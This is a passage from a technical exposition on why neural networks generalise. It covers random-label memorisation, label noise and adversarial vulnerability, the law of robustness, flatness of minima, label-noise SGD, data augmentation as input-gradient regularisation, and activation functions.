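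These networks had over a million weights and only 50,000 images to fit, so it is to be expected that some setting of the weights fits random labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d, which comes to about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10. It was more surprising that SGD found such a setting so easily, with no change to the learning rate schedule and only a small constant-factor increase in training time. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, and about 90% even with explicit regularisers.

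The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Its architecture, size and optimiser can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that neural networks don't have a simple model class, even if one counts only the functions that training can reach. An explanation of the gap has to involve the particular function that training finds.

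### Why conflicting labels force steep slopes

Any network that fits the labels +1 and −1 at two inputs a distance r apart must have a slope of at least 2/r somewhere on the line between them.

With true labels, the distance r from an image to the nearest one with a different label is at least the distance between the two classes. With random labels, two nearly identical photographs of the same ship can have opposite labels. Suppose the photographs are 2 apart, the nearest aircraft is 10 away from both, and the network's output must change by 2 between classes. Giving the photographs opposite labels then raises the required slope from 0.2 to 1. In a ten-class dataset, any two images get different random labels 90% of the time, so most images will have a different label from their nearest neighbour.

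The steep part can lie anywhere on the line between the two images, so the function can still be flat at both. Random labels therefore force a high Lipschitz constant, but only experiments can show whether they also raise the Jacobian norm at or near the data.

Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks and found that random labels raised both the Jacobian norm and the transition count. Differences in confidence could explain the higher norm but not the higher count, so memorising random labels seems to make the function bend more near the data.

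### Accurate but vulnerable

A network trained entirely on random labels does no better than chance on new data, so an attacker has no accuracy to reduce. The effect of label noise on robustness is therefore more useful to study when only some of the labels are wrong. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Overfitting is called benign when a network fits noisy labels perfectly and still does well on new data.

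In one experiment, researchers built a simple dataset from one image of a 0 and one of a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of the two images plus Gaussian noise. They flipped a fraction of the labels, trained a fully connected network, and then attacked it with 400 small gradient steps that together could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. The wrong labels did harm only when the network memorised them. When the Gaussian noise had variance 1, the network fitted all the flipped labels, and over a range of flip rates its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. When the variance was very small, the images of each digit were so similar that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both errors stayed low.

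In the network's internal representations, most successful attacks moved an image close to a mislabelled training image of the other class, which supports this explanation. After 20 iterations, the network classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not yet fitted the mislabelled ones. It was also much less vulnerable to attack at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both.

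In a convolutional network trained on the full MNIST dataset, error under attack again rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error. Label noise can therefore harm adversarial robustness more than it harms generalisation. But it isn't the only cause of vulnerability, and Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing the noisy labels doesn't make a network robust.

### A theorem about memorised noise

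Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that enough memorised noise makes any classifier vulnerable. Call a new input vulnerable if the classifier gives the wrong class to some point within a distance ρ of it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- N balls of radius ρ/2 are enough to cover all the inputs.
- Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others and of the image.
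- The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

If the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a quarter of new inputs are vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for two classes, and with more classes the guarantee weakens only by a constant factor.

In the proof, any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so one memorised wrong label makes every input of the same true class in that ball vulnerable. If a ball contains 50 training examples of that class and 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With enough data, nearly every well-populated ball contains a wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues had proved an earlier version that required dense balls containing only one class each, a condition the newer theorem does not need.

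However, it requires very many examples. With 100 balls, 10% label noise and δ = 0.05, it needs about 66,000, more than CIFAR-10 has. It takes more than 10⁵⁰⁰ balls to cover every possible MNIST image if each ball allows a change of 0.2 per pixel.

Assuming that real images lie on a surface of low dimension k doesn't make the theorem fit the experiments. Paleka and Sanyal consider a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 whose error under attack was about 80% both with 70% label noise and perturbations of 0.001 and with 10% noise and perturbations of 0.004. Perturbations four times as large reduce the number of balls by a factor of 4ᵏ. To make up for a sevenfold drop in noise, 4ᵏ would have to equal 7, so k would be about 1.4, which is too low because photographs vary in far more than one or two ways.

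A much stronger general theorem is impossible, because points drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a classifier can fit each wrong label within its own small region and leave almost all other inputs safe. Paleka and Sanyal prove that this is possible for up to 1.01ᵈ examples in d dimensions, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Real networks are much more vulnerable than such a classifier, presumably because memorising a wrong label changes their predictions over a much wider region than necessary.

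### Human errors do less harm

In the theorem, every image is equally likely to have a wrong label, but human annotators' mistakes don't follow this pattern. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. They compared these networks with others trained with the same proportion of labels wrong, but with the errors uniformly random. All the networks interpolated their training data.

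Uniform noise made the networks more vulnerable on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels. This is probably because the images people mislabel are unusual, so few new inputs resemble them and are affected by the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal found that a network does much worse on the images people had mislabelled when those images are left out of training, which suggests that they have few close neighbours.

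Experiments with uniform noise therefore probably exaggerate the harm that ordinary labelling mistakes do. Uniform noise is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random label flips cause at least half as much vulnerability as flips chosen by an attacker, if the random case allows perturbations twice as large and somewhat more data.

Unusual images also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normal network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 60,000 training images would have had a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still memorised roughly seven out of eight wrong labels.

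The adversarially trained network also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled training images. It then misclassified test images that closely resembled some of them. A normally trained network memorised the unusual images and classified the similar test images correctly. Training does not directly distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones, so methods that prevent memorisation of both lose some test accuracy.

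### Fitting noise smoothly takes many weights

Larger networks can fit noisy labels with gentler slopes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on how steep such a network must be. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and suppose that a network with p weights fits n examples with a mean squared error of σ² − ε, which is below the noise level. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

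(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where d is the input dimension and the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about one.

The law requires the weights to be of reasonable size and the network's output to depend smoothly on them. It also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function that changes slowly is nearly constant over most of the input distribution. In high dimensions, Gaussian data, points spread evenly over a sphere, and mixtures of such distributions satisfy this condition.

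The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry implies that a function with Lipschitz constant L can't be close to +1 on a large share of the inputs and close to −1 on another large share. At least one of these shares is at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that a given function fits n random labels is then about e^(−nd/L²). Among K functions, the chance that at least one fits the labels is at most K times this, so a fit is likely only if ln K is at least about nd/L². A network with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, so ln K is about p, and L must be at least about √(nd/p) for a fit to be likely.

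For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 12 for a network with one million weights and 1.2 for one with 100 million. The absolute values mean little without the constants, but the bound allows a slope ten times as gentle for a network with a hundred times as many weights.

Real images also have a lower effective dimension than their pixel count. If photographs behaved like 30-dimensional data, both bounds would be about ten times lower. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves an even weaker bound, of order √(n/p), that holds for any distribution. For CIFAR-10 and a million weights, it is only 0.22. The original law uses squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended it to common classification losses.

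Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks. Accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. The law suggests that smooth fitting needs one to ten million weights if MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150. They call this comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right dimension or noise level.

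Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness sets a lower bound on a function's steepest slope anywhere, not on its slope near the data. They point out that a function can fit noisy labels even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the law implies nothing about the Jacobian norm or geometric complexity. The law is compatible with the earlier finding that geometric complexity falls with width in very wide networks, but doesn't explain that finding.

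### Sharper minima, with and without memorisation

To study the effect on flatness, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on a small dataset they could control completely, two concentric circles with 50 points on each. The network had to separate the circles. They randomised between 0% and 90% of the labels and trained each network until it fitted every label, repeating each setting with 100 initialisations. They measured sharpness with relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, so rescaling the layers could not have caused the differences in sharpness.

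The networks trained on partly random labels had much sharper minima by both measures, and their decision boundaries were tight and irregular. They trained for 20,000 epochs, compared with 300 for the networks trained on clean labels. If anything, the longer training strengthens the comparison, because training longer with cross-entropy usually makes a network more confident, which flattens the loss.

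They then kept the labels correct and moved the circles closer together by increasing the inner circle's radius from zero to 0.9 times the outer circle's. If the outer radius is 1, the gap between the classes shrank from 1 to 0.1, and the slope needed to fit the labels rose from 2 to 20. Every network still had 100% test accuracy, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed.

This suggests that sharpness reflects how closely the decision boundary has to pass between training points. Random labels bring the boundary closer to the points by giving neighbouring points opposite labels, and moving the circles closer together does the same without any memorisation. Confidence may explain part of the effect of closer circles, since all these networks trained for 300 epochs and closer circles are harder to separate. The relative flatness values were also orders of magnitude larger with random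 labels than with close circles. A very sharp minimum could still be a sign of memorisation when the data are the same, but comparing sharpness between datasets can mislead.

A network that fits random labels doesn't have to end up at a sharp minimum either. Under cross-entropy, Qiao and Wang's construction fits them at an arbitrarily flat minimum by making the network extremely confident. The circles experiment shows only where SGD ended up on a dataset of 100 points.

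### Noise that the network has not memorised

Dherin and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. Geometric complexity fell as they increased the share of wrong labels from 0% to 25%, both for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. They changed the labels once, before training, so the networks could have memorised the wrong ones.

But they measured geometric complexity when test accuracy peaked, not at the end of training. Networks usually fit wrong labels last, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment, and test accuracy tends to fall as they do. At that peak, the networks had probably learned the true pattern but not most of the noise. Novak and colleagues compared networks that had fitted every label, so the two results come from different stages of training.

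Label noise that a network doesn't fit could well make it less sensitive to changes in its input. Suppose 5% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. If the network can't distinguish the wrong labels from the correct ones, its loss is lowest when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and each of the others about 0.0056. The difference between the correct class's logit and each of the others is then ln(0.95/0.0056), or about 5.1. With 25% of the labels wrong, the best difference is only 3.3. With clean labels, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. More noise therefore keeps the logits closer together, which should also make them change less between images, so a flatter minimum isn't needed to explain the lower sensitivity.

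Dherin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on theoretical work about random label noise that changes at every step. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied SGD with this kind of noise, which the network can't memorise because each example's label is different on every visit. Blanc and colleagues showed that, once the network fits the clean labels, the noise pushes it towards minima with smaller weight gradients.

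The two-weight network f(x) = b·a·x, with its single example x = 1, y = 1, shows how this works. Let e be the noisy label minus the output. A step with learning rate η adds ηeb to a and ηea to b. Expanding the squares gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) · old (a² − b²).

Without noise, e is zero at any minimum, so training that reaches (10, 0.1) stays there. If the label instead switches at random between 1 + σ and 1 − σ, e keeps changing and the difference a² − b² shrinks until the weights are close to the flattest minimum, a = b = 1, or its mirror image, a = b = −1. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the difference halves in about 28,000 steps or fewer.

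Blanc and colleagues' analysis covered only very small movements away from a minimum. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to the whole path of training. They prove that SGD with fresh label noise behaves as if it were minimising

L + (ησ²/B) · R,

where L is the training loss on clean labels and B is the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. At larger learning rates, R penalises large eigenvalues more heavily. For an eigenvalue at 95% of the 2/η stability limit, the penalty is about three times as large as the trace alone would give. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger noise all strengthen the push towards flat minima.

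Ordinary SGD stops moving once it fits every example, because the gradient of every batch is then zero. It stays there even if the minimum generalises badly, whereas fresh label noise lets it move to a flatter one. Some researchers therefore add label noise when training with large batches, if other regularisers are too weak.

Ma and Ying's inequality implies that fresh label noise should also lower input sensitivity under squared loss, provided the first-layer weights don't grow too much. Wrong labels in a fixed dataset may act like fresh noise early in training, when the network can't yet fit them individually. Once the network has memorised them, its errors on them vanish, and so does the noise that was pushing it towards flatter minima.

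## Does data augmentation work by making networks flatter and less sensitive?

Fresh label noise pushes SGD towards flat minima and thereby towards lower input sensitivity, while input noise affects sensitivity more directly. If training adds new random noise to an image each time the network receives it, the network has to give nearly the right output throughout a small neighbourhood of the image, so its output can't change quickly there. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for squared loss this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the input gradient.

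### What input noise penalises

Take a network with a single output f and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Add to x a vector Δ of independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance e. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the input and K the matrix of second derivatives. To second order,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀKΔ.

Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. The term g·Δ averages to zero, its square averages to e‖g‖², and ΔᵀKΔ averages to e·trace(K). Keeping only terms proportional to e,

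average loss ≈ ½(f(x) − y)² + ½e·‖g‖² + ½e·(f(x) − y)·trace(K).

The middle term penalises the squared input gradient. Averaged over the training set, this term equals e/2 times the geometric complexity, which Dherin and colleagues penalised directly.

The last term can be negative, and Bishop warns that a penalty containing second derivatives has no lower bound, so minimising it directly can cause difficulties. But the last term vanishes when the network fits the training data exactly, as *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) also notes. Noise prevents an exact fit, but the resulting error is small. For f(x) = w·x with the single example x = 1, y = 1, the average loss is ½(w − 1)² + ½ew², which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + e). With e = 0.01 the output is 0.990, so the error is about the size of e. In a network with curvature, the last term multiplies an error of this size by e again, so the term is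 negligible.

The penalty applies only to the slope at the training points. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) shows that ordinary noise training does not penalise the size of K, so the slope can be small at a training image but larger a short distance away. With two-class cross-entropy, the penalty also includes the factor p(1−p), so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

### Less sensitive overall, more sensitive to fog

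Training with Gaussian noise penalises the network's slope equally in every direction, but the slope won't necessarily fall in every direction, because the network still has to separate the classes.

Suppose two classes differ by 10 units in a broad feature, such as the pattern of light and dark across the image, and by 1 unit in fine texture. The output has to differ by 2 between them. A linear network with slope a along the broad feature and b along the texture must therefore satisfy 10a + b = 2. If both features contribute equally to the output difference, a = 0.1 and b = 1, and the squared gradient is 1.01. The smallest possible squared gradient is 0.04, at a = 0.198 and b = 0.020. A strong gradient penalty therefore reduces the squared gradient 25-fold but almost doubles the slope along the broad feature.

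In 2019, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues reported a trade-off of this kind in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Networks trained on noisy images were more robust to high-frequency corruptions, which change from one pixel to the next, but less robust to some low-frequency corruptions, such as fog and reduced contrast, which vary slowly across the image. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so noise hides the fine detail first and the network has to rely on the low-frequency content that remains.

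Yin and colleagues suggested more varied augmentation as a remedy, and later results support this. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, used AugMix, which blends an image with several randomly altered versions of itself. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error over 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and contrast changes, from 30.5% to 15.2%. Error on some individual corruptions could still have risen.

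### Shifts and rotations

Most augmentation moves or alters the image in a structured way instead of adding noise. Let v be the direction in which the pixel values start to change as an image shifts to the right. A small random shift t, with mean zero and variance s², changes the image by about t·v. The same calculation as before gives the penalty

½s²·(g·v)²,

plus a term that vanishes when the network fits the data. Only the slope along v counts. Vertical shifts and rotations each add one more direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so these three transformations leave 3,069 directions unpenalised at each image. (A horizontal flip moves the image too far for this calculation, and works more like an extra training example.)

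The penalised directions run along the data manifold, because a shifted photograph of a ship is still a realistic one. The experiments with blended images suggested that sensitivity along such directions matters most for new data. Augmentation could therefore improve generalisation substantially while barely changing the Jacobian norm, which combines sensitivity in every direction. If the squared slopes were equal in all 3,072 directions, removing the slopes in three of them would lower the squared norm by only 0.1%.

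Yet the norm did fall in Novak and colleagues' comparison of networks trained with and without augmentation. One likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every image. For example, a linear network might multiply a row of 32 pixels by 32 weights and add up the results. If the row wraps around at its ends, shifting it by one pixel leaves the output unchanged for every possible row only if all the weights are equal. The network then responds only to the row's average brightness, so it has lost its sensitivity in 31 of 32 input directions. Each image removes sensitivity in only one direction, but the losses add up across images because the weights are shared.

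These pairs are weaker evidence than Novak and colleagues' other three comparisons. The transition count is measured along horizontal shifts of an image, which training also used, so a lower count is little evidence of lower sensitivity in other directions. The Jacobian norm covers those directions, but the augmented networks did not have to reach 100% training accuracy. A network that fits its data less closely can have smaller logits with gentler slopes, so incomplete fitting could explain some of the reduction.

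Lower sensitivity to shifts is also unlikely to be the whole benefit. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) report in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* that augmentations that encourage an invariance can help more than the invariance alone, especially for small and medium-sized training sets. They also find that augmentation flattens the loss landscape by making training more random. Fresh label noise has a similar effect. With augmentation, each image appears in a different version on every pass, so the gradients need not vanish even when the network fits all the originals.

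### From flat in the inputs to flat in the weights

Yoo and Yoon offer another reason to expect flatter minima. Like Ma and Ying, they translate input changes into weight changes, but they use all the weights at once and work only to first order. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the input and J_θ their Jacobian with respect to the weights. An input change Δ has about the same effect on the outputs as a weight change V if

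JΔ = J_θV.

There are far more input coordinates than outputs, so if J has full rank, every V has a matching Δ. The shortest one is at most σ_max(J_θ)/σ_min(J) times as long as V, where σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. So if the loss is low at every input within a distance r of every training image, it is also low at every setting of the weights within a distance

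r · σ_min(J) / σ_max(J_θ)

of the trained ones. For CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured σ_min(J) = 0.20 and σ_max(J_θ) = 52.56. An input radius of 1 then guarantees a weight radius of 0.0038.

Applying this theory to augmentation requires assuming that the augmentation can produce every input in some ball around the original image. Gaussian noise can, but shifts and rotations produce only a thin surface of inputs within the ball, so strictly speaking the theory does not cover the most common augmentations.

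The resulting theorem concerns b, the distance the weights can move in any direction without changing the loss. It compares the sharpest network that has zero loss on the original images to the sharpest one that has zero loss on the augmented images. For the original images the smallest b is zero, since a flexible enough network can fit every image and be wrong immediately beside it. With augmentation, b is at least the radius above. But training may never reach the sharpest networks, and the theorem doesn't compare typical ones. Rescaling a ReLU network's layers can also make σ_max(J_θ) arbitrarily large, which shrinks the guaranteed radius towards zero. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so no network trained with it meets the zero-loss condition exactly.

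Yoo and Yoon also derive a bound on error under a change of data source, but its complexity term grows with the number of weights. For a network with two million weights trained on 50,000 images, the term exceeds 5 even if the whole weight space is only twice as wide as the flat region. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information at this scale, and the case for the theory depends on experiments.

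### Testing the flat-minima account

Yoo and Yoon trained a WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, with five augmentations and averaged three networks for each. They used AugMix; RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations; PixMix, which blends in other pictures; and DeepAugment and StyleAug, which pass the image through another neural network that changes its appearance.

The table shows three measures of sharpness for CIFAR-100, and lower values mean a flatter minimum on all three. The first, the noise measure, is one divided by the largest standard deviation of Gaussian weight noise that changes the loss by at most 0.05. The second is the average loss after adding weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The third is a worst-case measure based on Keskar and colleagues' sharpness. The table also shows the share of augmented images that lie within a distance of 0.5 of the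 original.

| Augmentation | Share close to original | Noise measure | Loss after weight noise | Worst-case sharpness | Error on corrupted images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 180 | 2.37 | 8.98 | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| AugMix | 9.93% | 156 | 1.87 | 8.35 | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| RandAugment | 3.78% | 151 | 1.67 | 7.95 | 46.6% | 74.2% |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 136 | 1.40 | 8.00 | 35.1% | 74.7% |
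| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 72 | 2.38 | 13.49 | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 135 | 3.39 | 42.82 | 70.9% | 38.8% |

As the theory predicts, the three augmentations that produce some images close to the original gave flatter minima on all three measures and reduced the error on corrupted images. The other two augmentations gave sharper minima on two of the measures and increased the error.

The details fit less well. PixMix produces about one-eightieth as many close images as AugMix but gave the lowest error. The share of its images within a distance of 0.01 of the original is 0.11%, almost the same as within 0.5, so most of its close images are probably near-exact copies, which do not fill a ball around the original. DeepAugment gave by far the flattest minimum on the noise measure, but its clean accuracy was almost 16 points below that of ordinary training.

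Yoo and Yoon also predicted little benefit from combining DeepAugment with StyleAug, since neither produces images close to the original. The combination had a 53.5% error rate on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, lower than with either method alone or with no augmentation.

StyleAug also did well on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that tests whether a network can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style. It raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, the best result of the five. An augmentation that changes an image's style should help with new styles, whether or not it produces images close to the original. How closely an augmentation resembles the later change to the inputs seems to matter at least as much as how well it covers the neighbourhood of the original image.

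### Sharper minima in matched comparisons

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite effect on flatness. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer (an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as language models) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained the two convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each comparison used ten random seeds, and for each seed all the training methods shared initial weights and data order. On the CIFAR datasets, they augmented the images with random cropping and flipping.

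The study measured relative flatness in the last layer, the Fisher-Rao norm, and "SAM sharpness", the average change in loss over 100 small perturbations of the weights. It also measured calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | SAM sharpness | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
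|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.000014 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.000034 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.000058 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.000087 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 0.19 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 0.13 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

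The baseline had the flattest minima on all three measures and the lowest test accuracy. Augmentation raised accuracy by almost 17 points. It also raised relative flatness 84-fold, and higher values of this measure mean sharper minima. When Mason-Williams and colleagues calculated the measures on the original training images instead of the augmented ones, relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm hardly changed. SAM sharpness fell to 0.016, which was still about a thousand times the baseline value.

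A baseline accuracy of 72% is low for ResNet-18, probably because the learning rate was only 0.001. But the pattern also appeared at a learning rate of 0.01 and with batches of 128 instead of 256. With both changes, augmentation raised accuracy from 85.0% to 92.3% and relative flatness from 8.8 to 2,865.

Sharper minima did not always come with better performance. Weight decay sharpened the minimum of ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets and improved calibration, but it did not improve accuracy. SAM sharpened the minima of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and of the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point both times. For ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered both available sharpness measures.

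Among the baselines alone, the higher learning rate and the smaller batch each gave flatter minima and higher test accuracy, consistent with the usual link between flatness and generalisation. Pooling networks from different training settings can therefore make flatness appear to help, even if regularisation raises both sharpness and accuracy within every setting.

### How much of this is confidence?

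Lower confidence could explain much of the extra sharpness that Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute to more complex functions.

The baseline ResNet-18 had a training loss of about 0.0001, so it typically gave the correct class a probability of around 0.9999. The augmented network's test accuracy and generalisation gap add up to a training accuracy of about 99%, so it misclassified about 1% of its training images. A misclassified image has a probability of at most 0.5 for its correct class and hence a loss of at least 0.69, so the augmented network's average training loss was at least about 0.0069, roughly 70 times the baseline's.

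Images the network is unsure about also add curvature. The two-class factor p(1−p) is 0.0001 at p = 0.9999 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. If 1% of the images lie near the decision boundary, they alone raise the average curvature about 25-fold. Images classified correctly but with less certainty raise it further. Differences in confidence could therefore account for a large part of the 84-fold rise.

The gap in training accuracy is wider in other experiments. With augmentation, the vision transformer reached only about 74% on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 about 71% on TinyImageNet, while their baselines fitted essentially all the training data. Each comparison is therefore between a network close to interpolating its training data and one far from doing so.

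The effect of SAM's radius ρ follows the same pattern. Sharpness jumped when the networks stopped fitting all their training images, whether or not generalisation improved. On CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.0025 to 0.05 increased relative flatness from 22 to 75, and the networks still fitted every training image. At ρ = 0.25, training accuracy was about 93% and relative flatness was 4,876. Test accuracy also rose, from 79.4% to 83.5%. At ρ = 0.5, the network fitted only about 65% of its training images and test accuracy was below the baseline, but relative flatness was still 4,156.

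The effect of weight decay on confidence is less obvious because the networks still fit their training data, but their calibration suggests that it lowered confidence. On CIFAR-100, weight decay reduced ResNet-18's calibration error from 0.220 to 0.099, while accuracy fell slightly, from 53.0% to 52.1%. If both networks were overconfident throughout, these figures imply that average confidence on test images fell from about 75% to 62%. Relative flatness rose about fourfold. A small drop in confidence on the training images would be enough to cause this, since lowering a probability from 0.9999 to 0.9996 quadruples the curvature.

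Another experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues comes close to holding confidence fixed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, and every network fitted the labels it was given, with training losses between 0.00010 and 0.00011. Relative flatness was only about 40% higher with entirely random labels (47) than with correct ones (34). The Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but they calculated it on the unaltered training set, whose labels the networks trained on random labels had not learned, so most of that rise probably reflects wrong answers. Relative flatness avoids this problem because the curvature of cross-entropy in the last layer doesn't depend on the labels.

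Confidence may not explain all the extra sharpness. Testing this would require comparing augmented and ordinary networks at the same training loss, or rescaling their logits before measuring sharpness.

### Small and large perturbations

The two studies also measure flatness at very different scales. Yoo and Yoon add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each weight. In a network with about two million weights, this moves the weights a total distance of about 70. Mason-Williams and colleagues compute SAM sharpness at a distance of 0.005ρ, which is 0.00025 for the standard ρ of 0.05. Their other two measures use derivatives at the minimum.

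Higher confidence can make a network look flatter under tiny perturbations but sharper under large ones. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.9999 and another gives it 0.99. For a tiny perturbation, the first looks about 99 times flatter, because p(1−p) is 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. But if a large perturbation reverses the sign of each network's logit, the loss rises to 9.2 for the first and 4.6 for the second. An augmentation that lowers confidence could therefore make a network sharper on Mason-Williams and colleagues' measures and flatter on Yoo and Yoon's.

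Scale may also explain why SAM appears to sharpen minima. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance of 0.05, which is 200 times the distance at which Mason-Williams and colleagues measured SAM sharpness. A network can have a lower loss at the edge of that region and still have more curvature at the centre.

The studies also differ in other ways. Yoo and Yoon used weight decay in every run, including those without augmentation, so their baseline was probably less confident. Rescaling the layers changes their measures but not relative flatness. Their theorem assumes that augmentation fills a ball around each image, which cropping and flipping don't do, so sharper minima after such training don't contradict it. Neither study reports how augmentation changes the input Jacobian, so their evidence about augmentation's effect on input sensitivity is indirect. It comes from accuracy on corrupted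 images and, in Yoo and Yoon's experiments, under adversarial attack.

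## Does the choice of activation function matter?

Augmentation acts on the data, so its effect on input sensitivity is indirect. The activation function is part of the network, and its slope is a factor in the input Jacobian. For a network with three hidden layers and weight matrices W₁ to W₄, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the logits as

J = W₄ · D₃ · W₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁,

where the diagonal matrix Dᵢ contains the slopes of the activation function at the units of hidden layer i.

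Suppose each of three hidden layers has a single unit and every weight is 1. A ReLU unit that is on has a slope of 1, so if all three are on, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to the input. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a slope of at most 0.25, which it reaches at z = 0. Three sigmoid units therefore give an output slope of at most 0.25³, or about 0.016.

But training changes the weights. If the weights into the three sigmoid units grow to 4, and the biases keep each unit's input at zero, the output slope is 4³ × 0.25³ = 1, the same as for ReLU. The network needs a steep slope between nearby training inputs of different classes, so an activation function with a gentler slope requires larger weights. We therefore can't predict how sensitive the trained network will be from the activation's slope alone.

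### ReLU and a saturating alternative

In Novak and colleagues' paired comparison of activation functions, ReLU networks tended to generalise better and to be less sensitive near the data than HardSigmoid networks. HardSigmoid, defined as min(max(z + 0.5, 0), 1), has a slope of 1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, so its maximum slope is the same as ReLU's.

The result surprised Novak and colleagues, because one would expect HardSigmoid units to dampen perturbations more than ReLU units do. A HardSigmoid unit can't output more than 1, and once it saturates, small changes in its input have no effect. A ReLU unit passes on changes of any size while its input is positive.

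Initialisation may explain part of the difference. Both kinds of network started from random weights with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The pixel values had unit variance, so the inputs to units in the first hidden layer had a variance of about 2. At that variance, 28% of HardSigmoid units start on the sloping part of the function, compared with 50% of ReLU units. Some networks started with weights eight times as large, which reduces the HardSigmoid share to 3.5% but leaves the ReLU share at 50%. Units on a flat part of the function pass back no gradient, so the HardSigmoid networks were probably harder to train.

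The comparison included only pairs in which both networks fitted every training image, so it covered only settings in which HardSigmoid trained successfully. Those HardSigmoid networks may have needed unusually large weights, and a better starting scale for the weights might have produced less sensitive networks. The transition count is also harder to interpret for pairs of ReLU and HardSigmoid networks than for the other pairs, because a HardSigmoid unit has two kinks and a ReLU unit has one.

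### Smooth functions and better gradients

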